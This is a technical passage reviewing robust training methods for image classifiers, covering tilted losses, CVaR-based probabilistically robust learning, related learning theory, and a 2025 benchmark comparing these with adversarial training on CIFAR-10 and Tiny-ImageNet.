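The method relies on wrong labels having high losses, which is likely when those labels are random. Li and colleagues also fitted lines to artificial data in which 40% or more of the points were outliers with a pattern of their own. With $t = -2$, the fitted line followed the outliers instead of the other points.

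A positive $t$ suits data with rare classes and a negative $t$ suits data with wrong labels, but real data can have both problems. Li and colleagues therefore also tilt twice, first over the examples within each class and then over the classes. They tested this on the HIV-1 data after increasing the class imbalance to 1:20 and shuffling 30% of the labels. Ordinary training classified 24.0% of the rare class correctly. A method that minimises only the loss under the worst reweighting got 5.1%, presumably because it concentrated on the mislabelled examples. Tilting by −2 within classes and by 50 across them got 77.8%, and raised overall accuracy from 83.1% to 90.0%.

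### Performance on new data

Later theory explains part of the success of negative tilts. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, bound the gap between the tilted loss on $n$ training examples and the true average loss on new data. The losses may be unbounded, provided the average of $\ell^{1+\epsilon}$ is finite for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The gap then shrinks as $n^{-\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$, which is $1/\sqrt n$ at $\epsilon = 1$. To get this rate, $t$ has to approach zero as the data set grows. With 10,000 examples and $\epsilon = 1$, $t$ would be about −0.01, ignoring constants, so the theorem is of little use for $t = -2$.

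A second bound covers training data that contains outliers. For an unbounded loss, a tiny share of outliers can shift the mean by any amount, so no bound on that shift can depend on their share alone. With a negative tilt, an outlier's exponential term lies between 0 and 1 however large its loss, and the bound stays finite. One term in the bound is proportional to the amount of contamination divided by $t^2$. A stronger tilt reduces this term but increases others, so some intermediate $t$ minimises the bound.

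Aminian and colleagues used this minimum to choose $t$ for a logistic regression with 1,000 training examples. When they added outliers equal to 35% of the training set, the average loss on clean data was 0.30 with ordinary training, 0.20 with the $t$ from the theory (−3.33) and 0.16 with the best $t$ from a search (−3.86). To calculate $t$ this way, a developer with real data would have to estimate the amount of contamination and the size of the losses.

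## Robustness to most perturbations instead of all

The exponent of the q-norm and the tilt $t$ control how much weight bad perturbations get, but neither is a failure rate that a developer could write into a requirement. Probabilistically robust learning, a method by Robey and colleagues, sets such a rate directly. It allows a model to fail on a share $\rho$ of the random perturbations of each input and trains it to handle the rest. Since the 1950s, operations researchers have used constraints that only need to hold with high probability. The premise is that preparing for the worst case requires large sacrifices mostly because of a few rare events.

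### A quantile in place of the maximum

For a loss that only counts errors, the objective is the share of examples on which the model fails too often:

$$\min_\theta\;\Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\text{the model misclassifies } x+\delta\big] > \rho\Big].$$

For other losses, a quantile replaces the maximum of adversarial training:

$$Q_\rho = \min\big\{u : \Pr_{\delta\sim\mu}[L(\theta,x+\delta,y) > u]\le\rho\big\}.$$

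For each example, the objective takes the lowest value that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of the perturbations, which is called the value-at-risk in finance. It then averages these values over the examples. At $\rho = 0$, each value is the maximum loss over all perturbations, except for a set with total probability zero.

If four equally likely perturbations of one image have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0, the quantile is 2.0 at $\rho = 0$ and 0.4 at $\rho = 25\%$. Only the perturbation at the quantile contributes to the gradient. At $\rho = 25\%$, training would therefore lower the loss of 0.4, and the loss of 2.0 would have no effect, however high it rose.

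Robey and colleagues accept that the q-norm and the tilted loss also lie between the average and the worst case, but they object to both. They argue that the gradient of the tilted loss becomes unstable at large $t$ in deep networks, and that $t$, like $q$, has no clear relationship to robustness. The claim about $t$ and robustness is too strong, because a low tilted loss does limit the failure rate. An image with a tilted loss of 0.3 at $t = 10$ has at most an $e^{10(0.3-0.693)}$, or 2%, chance of misclassification. But a developer can only calculate this limit after training, whereas they can set the tolerance in advance through $\rho$.

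### CVaR as a substitute

The quantile is hard to minimise because it isn't convex or smooth. Robey and colleagues therefore train on the CVaR of the worst share $\rho$ of each example's perturbations, so the tail fraction $\alpha$ equals $\rho$. CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile.

The substitution changes which perturbations matter. The quantile ignores the worst share $\rho$, while CVaR averages over exactly that share.

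| $\rho$ | Quantile | Its weights on 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2.0 | CVaR | Its weights on 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4 | 0%, 0%, 100%, 0% | 2.0 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.2 | 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% |
| 75% | 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.87 | 0%, 33%, 33%, 33% |

Like a low quantile, a low CVaR guarantees that the model classifies most perturbations of an image correctly. If the image's CVaR at $\rho = 1\%$ is below 0.693, the model misclassifies at most 1% of them.

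*It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a loss that only counts errors, CVaR equals $\min(s/\rho,\,1)$, where $s$ is the share of perturbations that the model misclassifies and $\rho$ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, an image that the model misclassifies on 0.5% of its perturbations counts as half an error under CVaR and as no error under the quantile.

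### The algorithm

Robey and colleagues use the threshold formula for CVaR, with a separate threshold $\tau_j$ for each image $j$. For each batch of $B$ images, the algorithm does the following.

1. Draw $M$ random perturbations of every image and compute their losses $\ell_{jk}$.
2. Compute the slope of the CVaR formula with respect to each threshold: $g_j = 1 - \frac{1}{\rho M}\sum_k \mathbf{1}[\ell_{jk}\ge\tau_j]$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The slope is zero when exactly a share $\rho$ of the losses reach the threshold.
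3. Move each threshold against its slope: $\tau_j\leftarrow\tau_j-\eta_\tau\,g_j$, with step size $\eta_\tau$.
4. Repeat the first three steps until the thresholds have moved $T$ times.
5. Hold the thresholds fixed and compute the gradient for the model, $\frac{1}{\rho M B}\sum_{j,k}\nabla_\theta\max(0,\,\ell_{jk}-\tau_j)$.
6. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters and go on to the next batch.

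Unlike an attack, the algorithm never differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels. Robey and colleagues used 20 draws, the most they tried, because more draws gave more robustness. Using more than ten threshold updates generally did not improve results significantly.

They describe the method as requiring considerably less computation than adversarial training, but this depends on the settings. With 20 draws and five threshold updates, which Bungert and colleagues used in the same code, the steps above take 100 forward passes and 20 backward passes per image. PGD training with ten rounds takes 11 of each. However, the 20 draws can run in parallel, unlike the rounds of PGD.

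A small $\rho$ makes training erratic, as it does for CVaR over a data set. At $\rho = 1\%$, on average only 0.2 of an image's 20 draws fall in the worst 1%, so even if every threshold is exactly right, about 82% of images contribute nothing to the step. The thresholds also change by large amounts relative to the losses, which are mostly below 1. With the step size of 1.0 that Robey and colleagues chose, a single draw above the threshold raises it by 4, and having none lowers it by 1.

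Robey and colleagues found training unstable at small $\rho$. They chose $\rho$ by cross-validation from eight values between 0.01 and 4.0, and were surprised that larger values tended to make the models more robust to random perturbations.

The algorithm still runs when $\rho$ is above 1, although a share above 100% has no meaning. When $\rho$ is 1 or more, the slope $g_j$ is never negative, so the threshold can only fall. Once the threshold is below all the losses, the gradient in the fifth step is the gradient of the mean loss divided by $\rho$. The method is then random-noise training with 20 draws per image and a lower learning rate.

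### The two ends of the range

Robey and colleagues say the algorithm covers the whole range from the average loss under random noise to the worst case. It does reach the average, because the CVaR at $\rho = 100\%$ is the mean.

Estimating CVaR from $M$ random perturbations doesn't reach the worst case, because the estimate uses only the losses at those draws. When $\rho$ is below $1/M$, the CVaR of the $M$ losses is the largest of them. With 20 draws, lowering $\rho$ from 5% to one in a million therefore leaves the estimated objective unchanged. The largest of 20 losses lies, on average, at about the edge of the worst 5% of losses over all perturbations.

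An attack can lower a model's score much further than random sampling can. One example is a linear score that gives equal weight to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, where each value can change by up to the same amount. The worst perturbation lowers this score by 96 times its standard deviation under uniform noise, while the worst of 20 random draws lowers it by about 1.9 standard deviations. A million draws would reach only about 5, so taking more samples can't close the gap.

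Robey and colleagues also remark that the quantile objective becomes the average loss at $\rho = 50\%$ for symmetric noise, such as uniform or Gaussian noise. The quantile is then the median loss, which equals the mean if the loss values are distributed symmetrically, but symmetric noise doesn't guarantee this. For example, if $\delta$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and the loss is $\delta^2$, the mean is 1/3 and the median is 1/4. If a model misclassifies 30% of an image's perturbations, its average error on them is 30% but the median error is zero. The remark does hold for a loss that changes linearly with the perturbation.

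Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the quantile objective doesn't approach the average for every noise distribution. They consider this unimportant because developers will mostly want a $\rho$ close to zero.

### A tolerance in many dimensions

Robey and colleagues calculate exactly how much a tolerance helps in one simple case. Two classes of points are normally distributed around the centres $m$ and $-m$ in $d$ dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The classifier is linear, and the perturbations are uniform in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the distance $\|m\|$ from the origin to each centre.

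Requiring robustness to every perturbation has the same effect as moving both centres towards the origin by $\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of $\rho$, they move by only $v_\rho$, the distance from the centre of the ball at which a flat cut slices off a share $\rho$ of its volume. This distance is $\varepsilon$ at $\rho = 0$ and zero at $\rho = 50\%$. For values in between and large $d$,

$$v_\rho\approx\frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d},$$

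where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is small because, in many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre. A random perturbation therefore hardly moves a point towards the decision boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, $v_\rho$ is 4.2% of $\varepsilon$ at $\rho = 1\%$ and 8.6% at one in a million.

Suppose the classes are equally common, $\|m\| = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The lowest possible error on unperturbed points is 2.3%. If a point counts as an error whenever any perturbation of it fails, the lowest possible error is 15.9%, whatever the number of dimensions $d$. If a point counts as an error only when more than 1% of its perturbations fail, the lowest possible error is 2.5% in 3,072 dimensions. The gap to the ordinary error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for every positive tolerated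 fraction $\rho$, but stays constant at $\rho = 0$. Robey and colleagues derive the same rates for linear regression.

These gaps come from counting errors in different ways and don't measure how much clean accuracy a classifier loses by being robust. When the classes are equally common, the same classifier is best by all three counts, so even full robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy here.

The result also shows that the tolerant criterion is easy to satisfy in high dimensions. A point only $0.09\,\varepsilon$ from the boundary passes with a tolerance of one in a million, even though an attacker can push it across using less than a tenth of the allowed distance.

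### How many examples training needs

A tolerance can also reduce the number of training examples needed. In learning theory, the number that guarantees a nearly optimal model grows in proportion to the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples on which a set of models can produce every possible pattern of right and wrong answers.

For any share $\rho_0$ below 50%, Robey and colleagues construct a set of models that needs more examples for worst-case training than for tolerant training. They choose $m$ inputs that are far apart, where $m$ is about $\log_2(1/\rho_0)+1$, and mark out many tiny regions around each. They assign each region a code of $m$ binary digits, and a code appears around the third input, for example, only if its third digit is 1. Each code has one model, which gives one answer in the regions with that code and a different answer everywhere else. In the worst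 case, the model with the code 101 fails on the first and third inputs, so the models together produce every pattern of failures and the VC dimension is at least $m$. But the regions with any one code take up at most a share $\rho_0$ of a perturbation set. If the tolerance is between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$, these regions don't change whether a model counts as failing on an input, and the VC dimension drops to 1, the same as for ordinary training.

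The saving is modest, with $m$ equal to 8 at $\rho_0 = 1\%$ and 21 at $\rho_0 = 10^{-6}$. The theorem also covers only a specially constructed set of models, and the set is different for each $\rho_0$. Robey and colleagues say in their introduction that the method has the same sample complexity as ordinary training, but the theorem doesn't establish this for neural networks.

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) show in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that a small change to the construction gives the opposite result. Around each input, they add a region of probability exactly $\rho$ in which every model is wrong. This uses up the whole tolerance, so whether a model fails again depends on the tiny coded regions. Therefore, for every $\rho$ below 100%, there is a set of models with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn reliably, however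 many examples it gets. A proper learner must return a model from the given set, as ordinary training of a neural network does.

The difficulty comes from the jump in the loss at the threshold. Raman and colleagues prove that minimising the training loss works for any set of models with finite VC dimension if the loss has no jumps and a bounded slope as a function of the share $s$ of perturbations that cause an error. One example is $\min(s/\rho,\,1)$, the CVaR of the error-counting loss. Robey and colleagues adopted CVaR because it is easier to compute, but it also has a guarantee that the quantile lacks. The number of training examples the bound requires grows as $1/\rho^2$, so at $\rho = 1\%$ it is about 10,000 times as large as for the average error under noise.

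Raman and colleagues also prove two guarantees for models judged by the threshold itself. First, if training tolerates failure on 1% of perturbations and the final test tolerates 2%, the model does nearly as well on that test as the best model does on the 1% test. The number of examples needed grows as the inverse square of the difference between the two tolerances. Second, with enough examples, worst-case training produces a model whose error at any chosen positive $\rho$, under any noise distribution over the perturbation set, is at most slightly above the lowest possible worst-case error.

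### Misclassified inputs that cost nothing

The quantile objective leaves out the unperturbed input. If a model misclassifies an image but classifies 99.5% of the image's perturbations correctly, the image counts as correct at $\rho = 1\%$. Bungert and colleagues illustrate this with two data points and a classifier whose boundary has a thin spike reaching one of them. The classifier gets that point wrong, so its clean accuracy is 50%, but its loss under the quantile objective is zero.

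They repair the objective by taking the larger of two losses for each example:

$$\max\big\{L(\theta,x,y),\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho\big\}.$$

When the loss only counts errors and the quantile replaces CVaR, the repaired objective is the clean error plus a second term. This term is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly when unperturbed but misclassifies under more than a share $\rho$ of perturbations. Such examples lie close to the decision boundary, so the term acts as a penalty on the boundary's length. The modified algorithm also computes the loss of the unperturbed image, and trains on that loss if it is higher than the CVaR.

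Bungert and colleagues then examine both ends of the range for the error-counting loss. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the lowest possible CVaR approaches the lowest possible adversarial error, with or without the repair. This result assumes that the classifier is unrestricted and that the noise meets mild conditions, as uniform noise in a ball does. The best classifiers do not necessarily become adversarially robust, because they can keep a wrong label at an isolated point that an attacker can find but random noise has zero probability of hitting.

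At the other end, Bungert and colleagues let $\rho$ in the formula $\min(s/\rho,\,1)$ grow beyond 1. The repaired objective then approaches the ordinary clean error, while the original approaches zero for every classifier. No value of $\rho$ turns the original into ordinary training, so they conclude that it doesn't interpolate between ordinary and adversarial training. This is correct if ordinary training means training on clean data, but at $\rho = 1$ the original does equal the average error under random noise.

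The hard threshold also does not determine the shape of the decision boundary. Suppose two examples of different classes have overlapping perturbation sets, and the tolerance is nine-tenths of the overlap. A classifier can then divide the overlap in any pattern, however jagged, and have no loss as long as it assigns each class between 40% and 60% of it. Bungert and colleagues prove that a best classifier always exists for the CVaR objectives, but have no such proof for the hard threshold.

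Bungert and colleagues also looked for the flaw in a CIFAR-10 model trained at $\rho = 1\%$. For each image that the model misclassified, they drew 100 random perturbations. The model also misclassified all 100 perturbed versions of the vast majority of these images, but for a few images it got most of them right. The repair didn't clearly reduce the number of these exceptions, which they attribute to the sampling error in the CVaR.

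### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues compared their method with others on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. To measure probabilistic robustness, they drew 100 random perturbations of each test image. At $\rho = 1\%$, an image counts as correct if the model classifies at least 99 of the 100 perturbed versions correctly. The baseline DALE is an adversarial training method that the same researchers and a colleague proposed in 2021.

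| Training | Clean accuracy | Under noise | Under PGD | At $\rho = 10\%$ | At $\rho = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 79.17% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 86.35% | 79.19% |
| Tilted loss | 93.19% | 89.95% | 8.93% | 84.42% | 76.46% |
| q-norm | 85.07% | 84.41% | 3.24% | 79.50% | 74.76% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.32% |
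| DALE | 84.83% | 84.69% | 50.02% | 83.77% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 88.55% |

The new method is the most accurate under random noise and at both tolerances, and its clean accuracy almost matches ordinary training. At $\rho = 1\%$ it beats PGD training by 6.2 points and DALE by 5.7, so its lead over DALE is slightly less than the six points over all baselines that the paper reports. The lead over PGD training comes from higher clean accuracy, since the new method's accuracy falls by 5.3 points between clean data and $\rho = 1\%$, compared with 2.1 for PGD training.

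This method does not protect against an attacker. Its accuracy under PGD is 0.71%, lower than that of ordinary training, so a developer who expects deliberate attacks can't use it as a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training.

With only 100 draws per image, the measure is also imprecise at $\rho = 1\%$. An image that fails on 2% of all perturbations still has a 40% chance of passing.

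The tilted loss and the q-norm did worse than ordinary training at both tolerances, but this is weak evidence against the two families. Robey and colleagues chose $t$ from values between 0.1 and 50. At $t = 0.1$ the tilted loss is almost the mean, so a well-tuned version should at least match noise training at these tolerances. For the q-norm, they tried only three values of $q$ (10, 100 and 1,000) and used the sampler that Rice and colleagues had found difficult to use for training on CIFAR-10.

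The gains were smaller on two other data sets. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, the method reached 91.74% at $\rho = 1\%$, compared with 89.92% for noise training. On handwritten digits it reached 98.54%, compared with 98.34% for PGD training. However, its accuracy on the digits under attack was 26.03%, while PGD training reached 94.45%.

Bungert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same code, training at four values of $\rho$ and averaging over three runs. The last two columns both give the accuracy for a tolerance of 1%.

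| $\rho$ in training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | At $\rho = 1\%$ | At $\rho = 1\%$, repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.73% | 0.24% | 69.96% | 68.80% |
| 10% | 88.28% | 0.19% | 78.28% | 78.81% |
| 30% | 89.97% | 7.20% | 80.87% | 80.93% |
| 50% | 90.74% | 1.99% | 81.57% | 81.21% |

Training with a tolerance of 1% gave the worst accuracy when measured at that tolerance, nine points below what Robey and colleagues report for ordinary training. Accuracy under attack didn't rise steadily as $\rho$ fell, although Robey and colleagues found that lowering $\rho$ made their models more robust to attacks. Both results are consistent with the problems with small samples. Bungert and colleagues also note that the algorithms have limitations at very small $\rho$.

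The best accuracy in the repeat by Bungert and colleagues is 81.57%, seven points below the original 88.55% and slightly below PGD training. One possible reason is that they tried values of $\rho$ only up to 50%, while Robey and colleagues searched up to 4.0. If the best value for Robey and colleagues was 1 or more, their result came from training on the average loss of 20 noisy copies of each image, without giving extra weight to the worst ones.

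The noise baseline in the original comparison reached only 79.19% and was no more accurate under noise than ordinary training, even though it had trained on that noise. In the 2025 tests by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, noise training cut the average failure rate under noise from 2.4% to 0.9%. The original noise baseline may therefore have been unusually weak, which would make CVaR's advantage look larger than it is.

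## A benchmark of risk-based losses against adversarial training

The 2022 CIFAR-10 experiments and their repeat gave different results for how well CVaR training works. In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues published a much larger comparison, with 229 models of 10 architectures on 7 image data sets. They conclude that adversarial training usually makes predictions more robust to random noise than losses designed for that purpose do. This seems to contradict Robey and colleagues, whose CVaR method beat PGD training under random noise. Much of the contradiction disappears when misclassified images are scored the same way in both studies.

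### Methods and measures

Zhang and colleagues count 13 training methods. One is ordinary training and six are adversarial: PGD training and five variants. Four of the variants, TRADES, MART, ALP and CLP, add a penalty when the model's predictions for the original and the attacked image differ. The fifth variant, KL-PGD, is new and has no such penalty. Its attack searches for the perturbation that changes the predicted probabilities most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the model then trains on the attacked image with the usual cross-entropy loss.

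Risk-based training replaces the maximum in adversarial training with a statistic $\mathcal R$ of the loss under random perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{R}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big)\Big].$$

If $\mathcal R$ is the mean, this is noise training, which the benchmark runs with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. The other choices for $\mathcal R$ are CVaR and the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR). The last method, AT-PR, is a hybrid that attacks each image but doesn't simply train on the perturbation with the highest loss.

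The benchmark measures clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks, robustness to noise, the generalisation gap (the score on training images minus the score on test images) and training time. To measure robustness to noise, Zhang and colleagues draw 100 random perturbations of each test image and report the average chance that the model's prediction stays correct, along with the share of images that pass at a given tolerance. Both measures exclude images that the model misclassifies without noise.

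### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

The first table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All methods were trained with perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel value. The fourth column is the share of correctly classified images that pass at a tolerance of 1% under noise of up to 0.03, and the fifth is the average chance of staying correct under noise four times as large. The gap is also measured under noise of up to 0.03.

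| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Pass at 1% | Noise of 0.12 | Gap (points) | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | 47.07% | 6.24 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 94.90% | 70.48% | 4.83 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 92.56% | 68.27% | 3.90 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 94.85% | 11.40 | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 98.22% | 94.55% | 10.29 | 25 |
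| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 98.14% | 94.72% | 7.28 | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 95.46% | 11.69 | 160 |

Every adversarial method beats noise training and CVaR on these noise measures, and the lead grows when the noise is larger than in training. CVaR does worse than uniform-noise training on both measures and on clean accuracy, and takes 20 times as long.

The CVaR model also classified 33.45% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, but none under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. PGD had therefore failed to find perturbations that exist, so the model's accuracy under PGD isn't evidence of partial robustness to attackers.

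Tiny-ImageNet is a larger data set, with 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The table again shows a ResNet-18.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Pass at 1% | Noise of 0.12 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.92% | 0% | 85.02% | 69.34% | 33.76 |
| Uniform noise | 65.53% | 0% | 89.04% | 74.34% | 34.79 |
| CVaR | 62.70% | 0% | 87.63% | 70.82% | 36.44 |
| PGD | 50.11% | 16.33% | 97.54% | 92.68% | 41.36 |
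| TRADES | 50.38% | 17.72% | 97.58% | 92.35% | 35.93 |
| ALP | 47.36% | 18.78% | 97.94% | 91.33% | 32.40 |
| KL-PGD | 56.66% | 14.08% | 97.56% | 92.52% | 35.41 |

The pattern for noise is the same, but PGD training now lowers clean accuracy by almost 16 points. On CIFAR-10, the risk-based methods clearly had a smaller generalisation gap, but here that advantage mostly disappears. CVaR has a larger gap than TRADES, ALP and KL-PGD.

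The ranking has exceptions. On handwritten digits with the largest noise tested, 98.53% of the CVaR model's correct predictions stayed correct, compared with 97.78% of the PGD-trained model's.

### Why the two CIFAR-10 results disagree

Robey and colleagues divide the number of images that pass by the total number of test images, while Zhang and colleagues divide by the number that the model classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying Zhang's measure by clean accuracy gives Robey's. This conversion is approximate because a few images are misclassified without noise but pass with it. The table gives both versions for a tolerance of 1%.

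| Training | 2022, all images | 2022, correct images only | 2025, all images | 2025, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 89.8% |
| Uniform noise | 79.2% | 84.1% | 89.4% | 94.9% |
| CVaR | 88.6% | 94.4% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| PGD | 82.3% | 97.6% | 82.2% | 98.0% |

In both papers, CVaR beats PGD training when the measure includes all images but loses to it when the measure includes only correctly classified images. The two papers rank these methods differently because they use different measures.

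Zhang and colleagues treat the 2022 measure as a likely mistake, arguing that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer under noise isn't robust in any meaningful sense. This is reasonable, but the 2022 scores don't count such answers as successes. If they did, the PGD-trained model would have scored far above its clean accuracy of 84.38%, because most misclassified images stay misclassified under noise. It scored 82.32%.

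Counting only the images a model classifies correctly without noise shows how often noise spoils a correct answer. Someone with a noisy camera will usually care more about how often the model is right under noise, which requires counting all images. Leaving out misclassified images also gives less accurate models an easier test, because the images they classify correctly tend to be the easy ones.

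After the conversion, the PGD scores agree to within 0.2 points, which suggests the two tests are comparable. Both use uniform noise with 100 draws per image and nearly the same limit. But the noise-trained model scores 89.4% in the benchmark and 79.2% in the 2022 test, which supports the suspicion that the 2022 noise baseline was unusually weak. The ordinary model also scores six points higher in the benchmark, and neither the measure nor the noise distribution explains why.

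The two CVaR models also differ in accuracy. The 2022 model had 93.82% clean accuracy and 0.71% accuracy under PGD, compared with 89.91% and at least 33% for the benchmark model. Different choices of $\rho$ could explain this. Robey and colleagues may have chosen a $\rho$ of 100% or more, which amounts to noise training with 20 draws per image. Zhang and colleagues also used 20 draws, but they don't report $\rho$ in their list of settings. They may have used a value well below 100%, because their model's clean accuracy is close to the 89.97% that Bungert and colleagues got at $\rho = 30\%$.

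If so, both results suggest that extra weight on the worst random perturbations doesn't help. The benchmark's noise-trained model does slightly better than the best CVaR model from 2022, while using one random draw per image instead of 20.

### Accuracy at larger noise levels

The choice of measure also affects the comparison at larger noise levels. The table gives the approximate share of all CIFAR-10 test images that each model classifies correctly under uniform noise. As before, this is the benchmark's score multiplied by the model's clean accuracy.

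| Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

Uniform-noise training is best at the noise level used in training. Gaussian-noise training is best at noise levels of 0.08 and 0.10, and KL-PGD is best at 0.12. In the benchmark, Gaussian noise lowers every model's score somewhat more than uniform noise with the same limit. Training on this harsher noise probably helps the model at larger noise levels. A developer who expected noise of 0.12 could also train at that level, but these tests don't cover that option.

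Ordinary training can be enough for a large pretrained model. ViT-L, an image model with 307 million parameters, classifies about 86.7% of all test images correctly under noise of 0.12 after ordinary training and 85.6% after PGD training. But on CINIC-10, a harder data set with ten classes, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training classifies only 58% correctly under noise of 0.03, compared with 68% for PGD training and 84% for uniform-noise training.

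Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate methods against random noise may have little practical use, because adversarial training already provides this robustness "for free". This is a good argument for a developer who also expects attacks. It is weaker when random noise is the only concern, because PGD training lowers clean accuracy and takes much longer than noise training. The benchmark does support the narrower conclusion that complicated risk-based losses have little advantage over plain noise training.

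### The stability argument for the generalisation gap

Adversarially trained models often do much better on their training images than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, under a 20-step PGD attack, this gap is 25 points for PGD training and 0.04 points for uniform-noise training. The noise-trained model's gap is small because it fails on nearly every attacked image in both sets, not because it generalises well.

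The gaps under random noise are more informative, but they can't have been calculated with the benchmark's own definition of robustness. The PGD-trained model keeps 99.63% of its correct test predictions under noise of 0.03. No training score can exceed 100%, so the gap between training and test scores could be at most 0.37 points, but the reported gap is 11.4. The calculation must therefore include misclassified images, and much of the gap may come from ordinary overfitting rather than a loss of robustness.

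Zhang and colleagues explain the gaps with algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model depends on any single training example.

1. Take two training sets of $n$ examples that differ in only one example, and train a model on each with the same sequence of random choices.
2. The models stay identical until training draws the example that differs. This has a probability of $1/n$ at each step.
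3. After that, the models can drift apart. If the loss is smooth, similar models have similar gradients, and a step with learning rate $a$ multiplies the distance between the models by at most $1 + a\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the gradient can change.
4. In adversarial training, two almost identical models can have different worst perturbations. Their gradients can then differ by some amount $\eta$ however close the models are, so each step can add up to $a\eta$ to the distance.
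5. If no gradient is longer than $G$, models at a distance $D$ have losses that differ by at most $GD$ on any example. A small difference means that training on an example barely changes the loss on it, so the model can't do much better on training examples than on new ones.

For $T$ training steps, the resulting bound is

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac1n+\frac{2G^2+nG\eta}{\beta(n-1)}\,T.$$

When $\eta = 0$, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for a fixed number of steps. When $\eta$ is positive, a term of about $G\eta T/\beta$ remains however large the data set is. In the theorem, $\eta$ increases with the size of the allowed perturbations.

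The theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that the network is smooth, and that the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$ after $t$ steps. But cross-entropy has no upper limit, common networks have kinks, and the learning rate in the experiments stayed constant for most of training. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the gap, so a higher bound for adversarial training doesn't prove that its gap is larger.

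The argument works as intended for noise training because random perturbations don't depend on the model. As a result, $\eta$ is zero and the bound is the same as for ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues extend this to CVaR, but they show only that the difference between two models' gradients stays below a constant. Smoothness requires the difference to shrink as the models get closer, and CVaR doesn't meet this condition when it uses a finite number of draws. A perturbation's loss may be just above the threshold for one model and just below it for an almost identical one, so its gradient counts in full for the first and not at all for the second. This is the same kind of jump that $\eta$ describes. The proof also leaves out that training divides these gradients by $\rho$. The bound therefore doesn't explain CVaR's small gap on CIFAR-10, and CVaR has no such advantage on Tiny-ImageNet.

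A second theorem shows that penalizing the difference between predictions for original and attacked images can reduce $\eta$ if the penalty makes these predictions similar enough. This fits the CIFAR-10 results for TRADES, MART, ALP and CLP, whose gaps under attack are between 8 and 17 points, compared with 25 for PGD training. But KL-PGD has a gap of 14.6 points without a penalty, so using a different attack can also reduce the gap.

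### PRASS and the entropic value-at-risk

PRASS, which Tianle Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains on the EVaR of each example's losses under random perturbations. Unlike CVaR, EVaR gives every sampled loss some weight, unless its limit on how uneven the weights can be is loose enough to put all the weight on the largest loss.

If the tail fraction $\alpha$ is at most $1/M$ for $M$ draws, the CVaR and EVaR of the sample both equal its largest loss, so the two objectives are identical. With 20 draws, PRASS differs from CVaR training only for tail fractions above 5%, where EVaR puts more weight on the largest loss than CVaR does.

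Zhang and colleagues group PRASS with CVaR because both train on sampled perturbations in a similar way, and they give no separate scores or training times for PRASS. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes noise, CVaR and EVaR training as weak against worst-case attacks.

### AT-PR and wide regions of error

AT-PR changes which adversarial example the model trains on. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide by Xingyu Zhao, explains the idea by comparing the loss around an image to a landscape. PGD searches for the tallest peak, which may be so narrow that random noise rarely hits it. To reduce failures under noise, training should target the widest peak, which is the largest region where the model is wrong.

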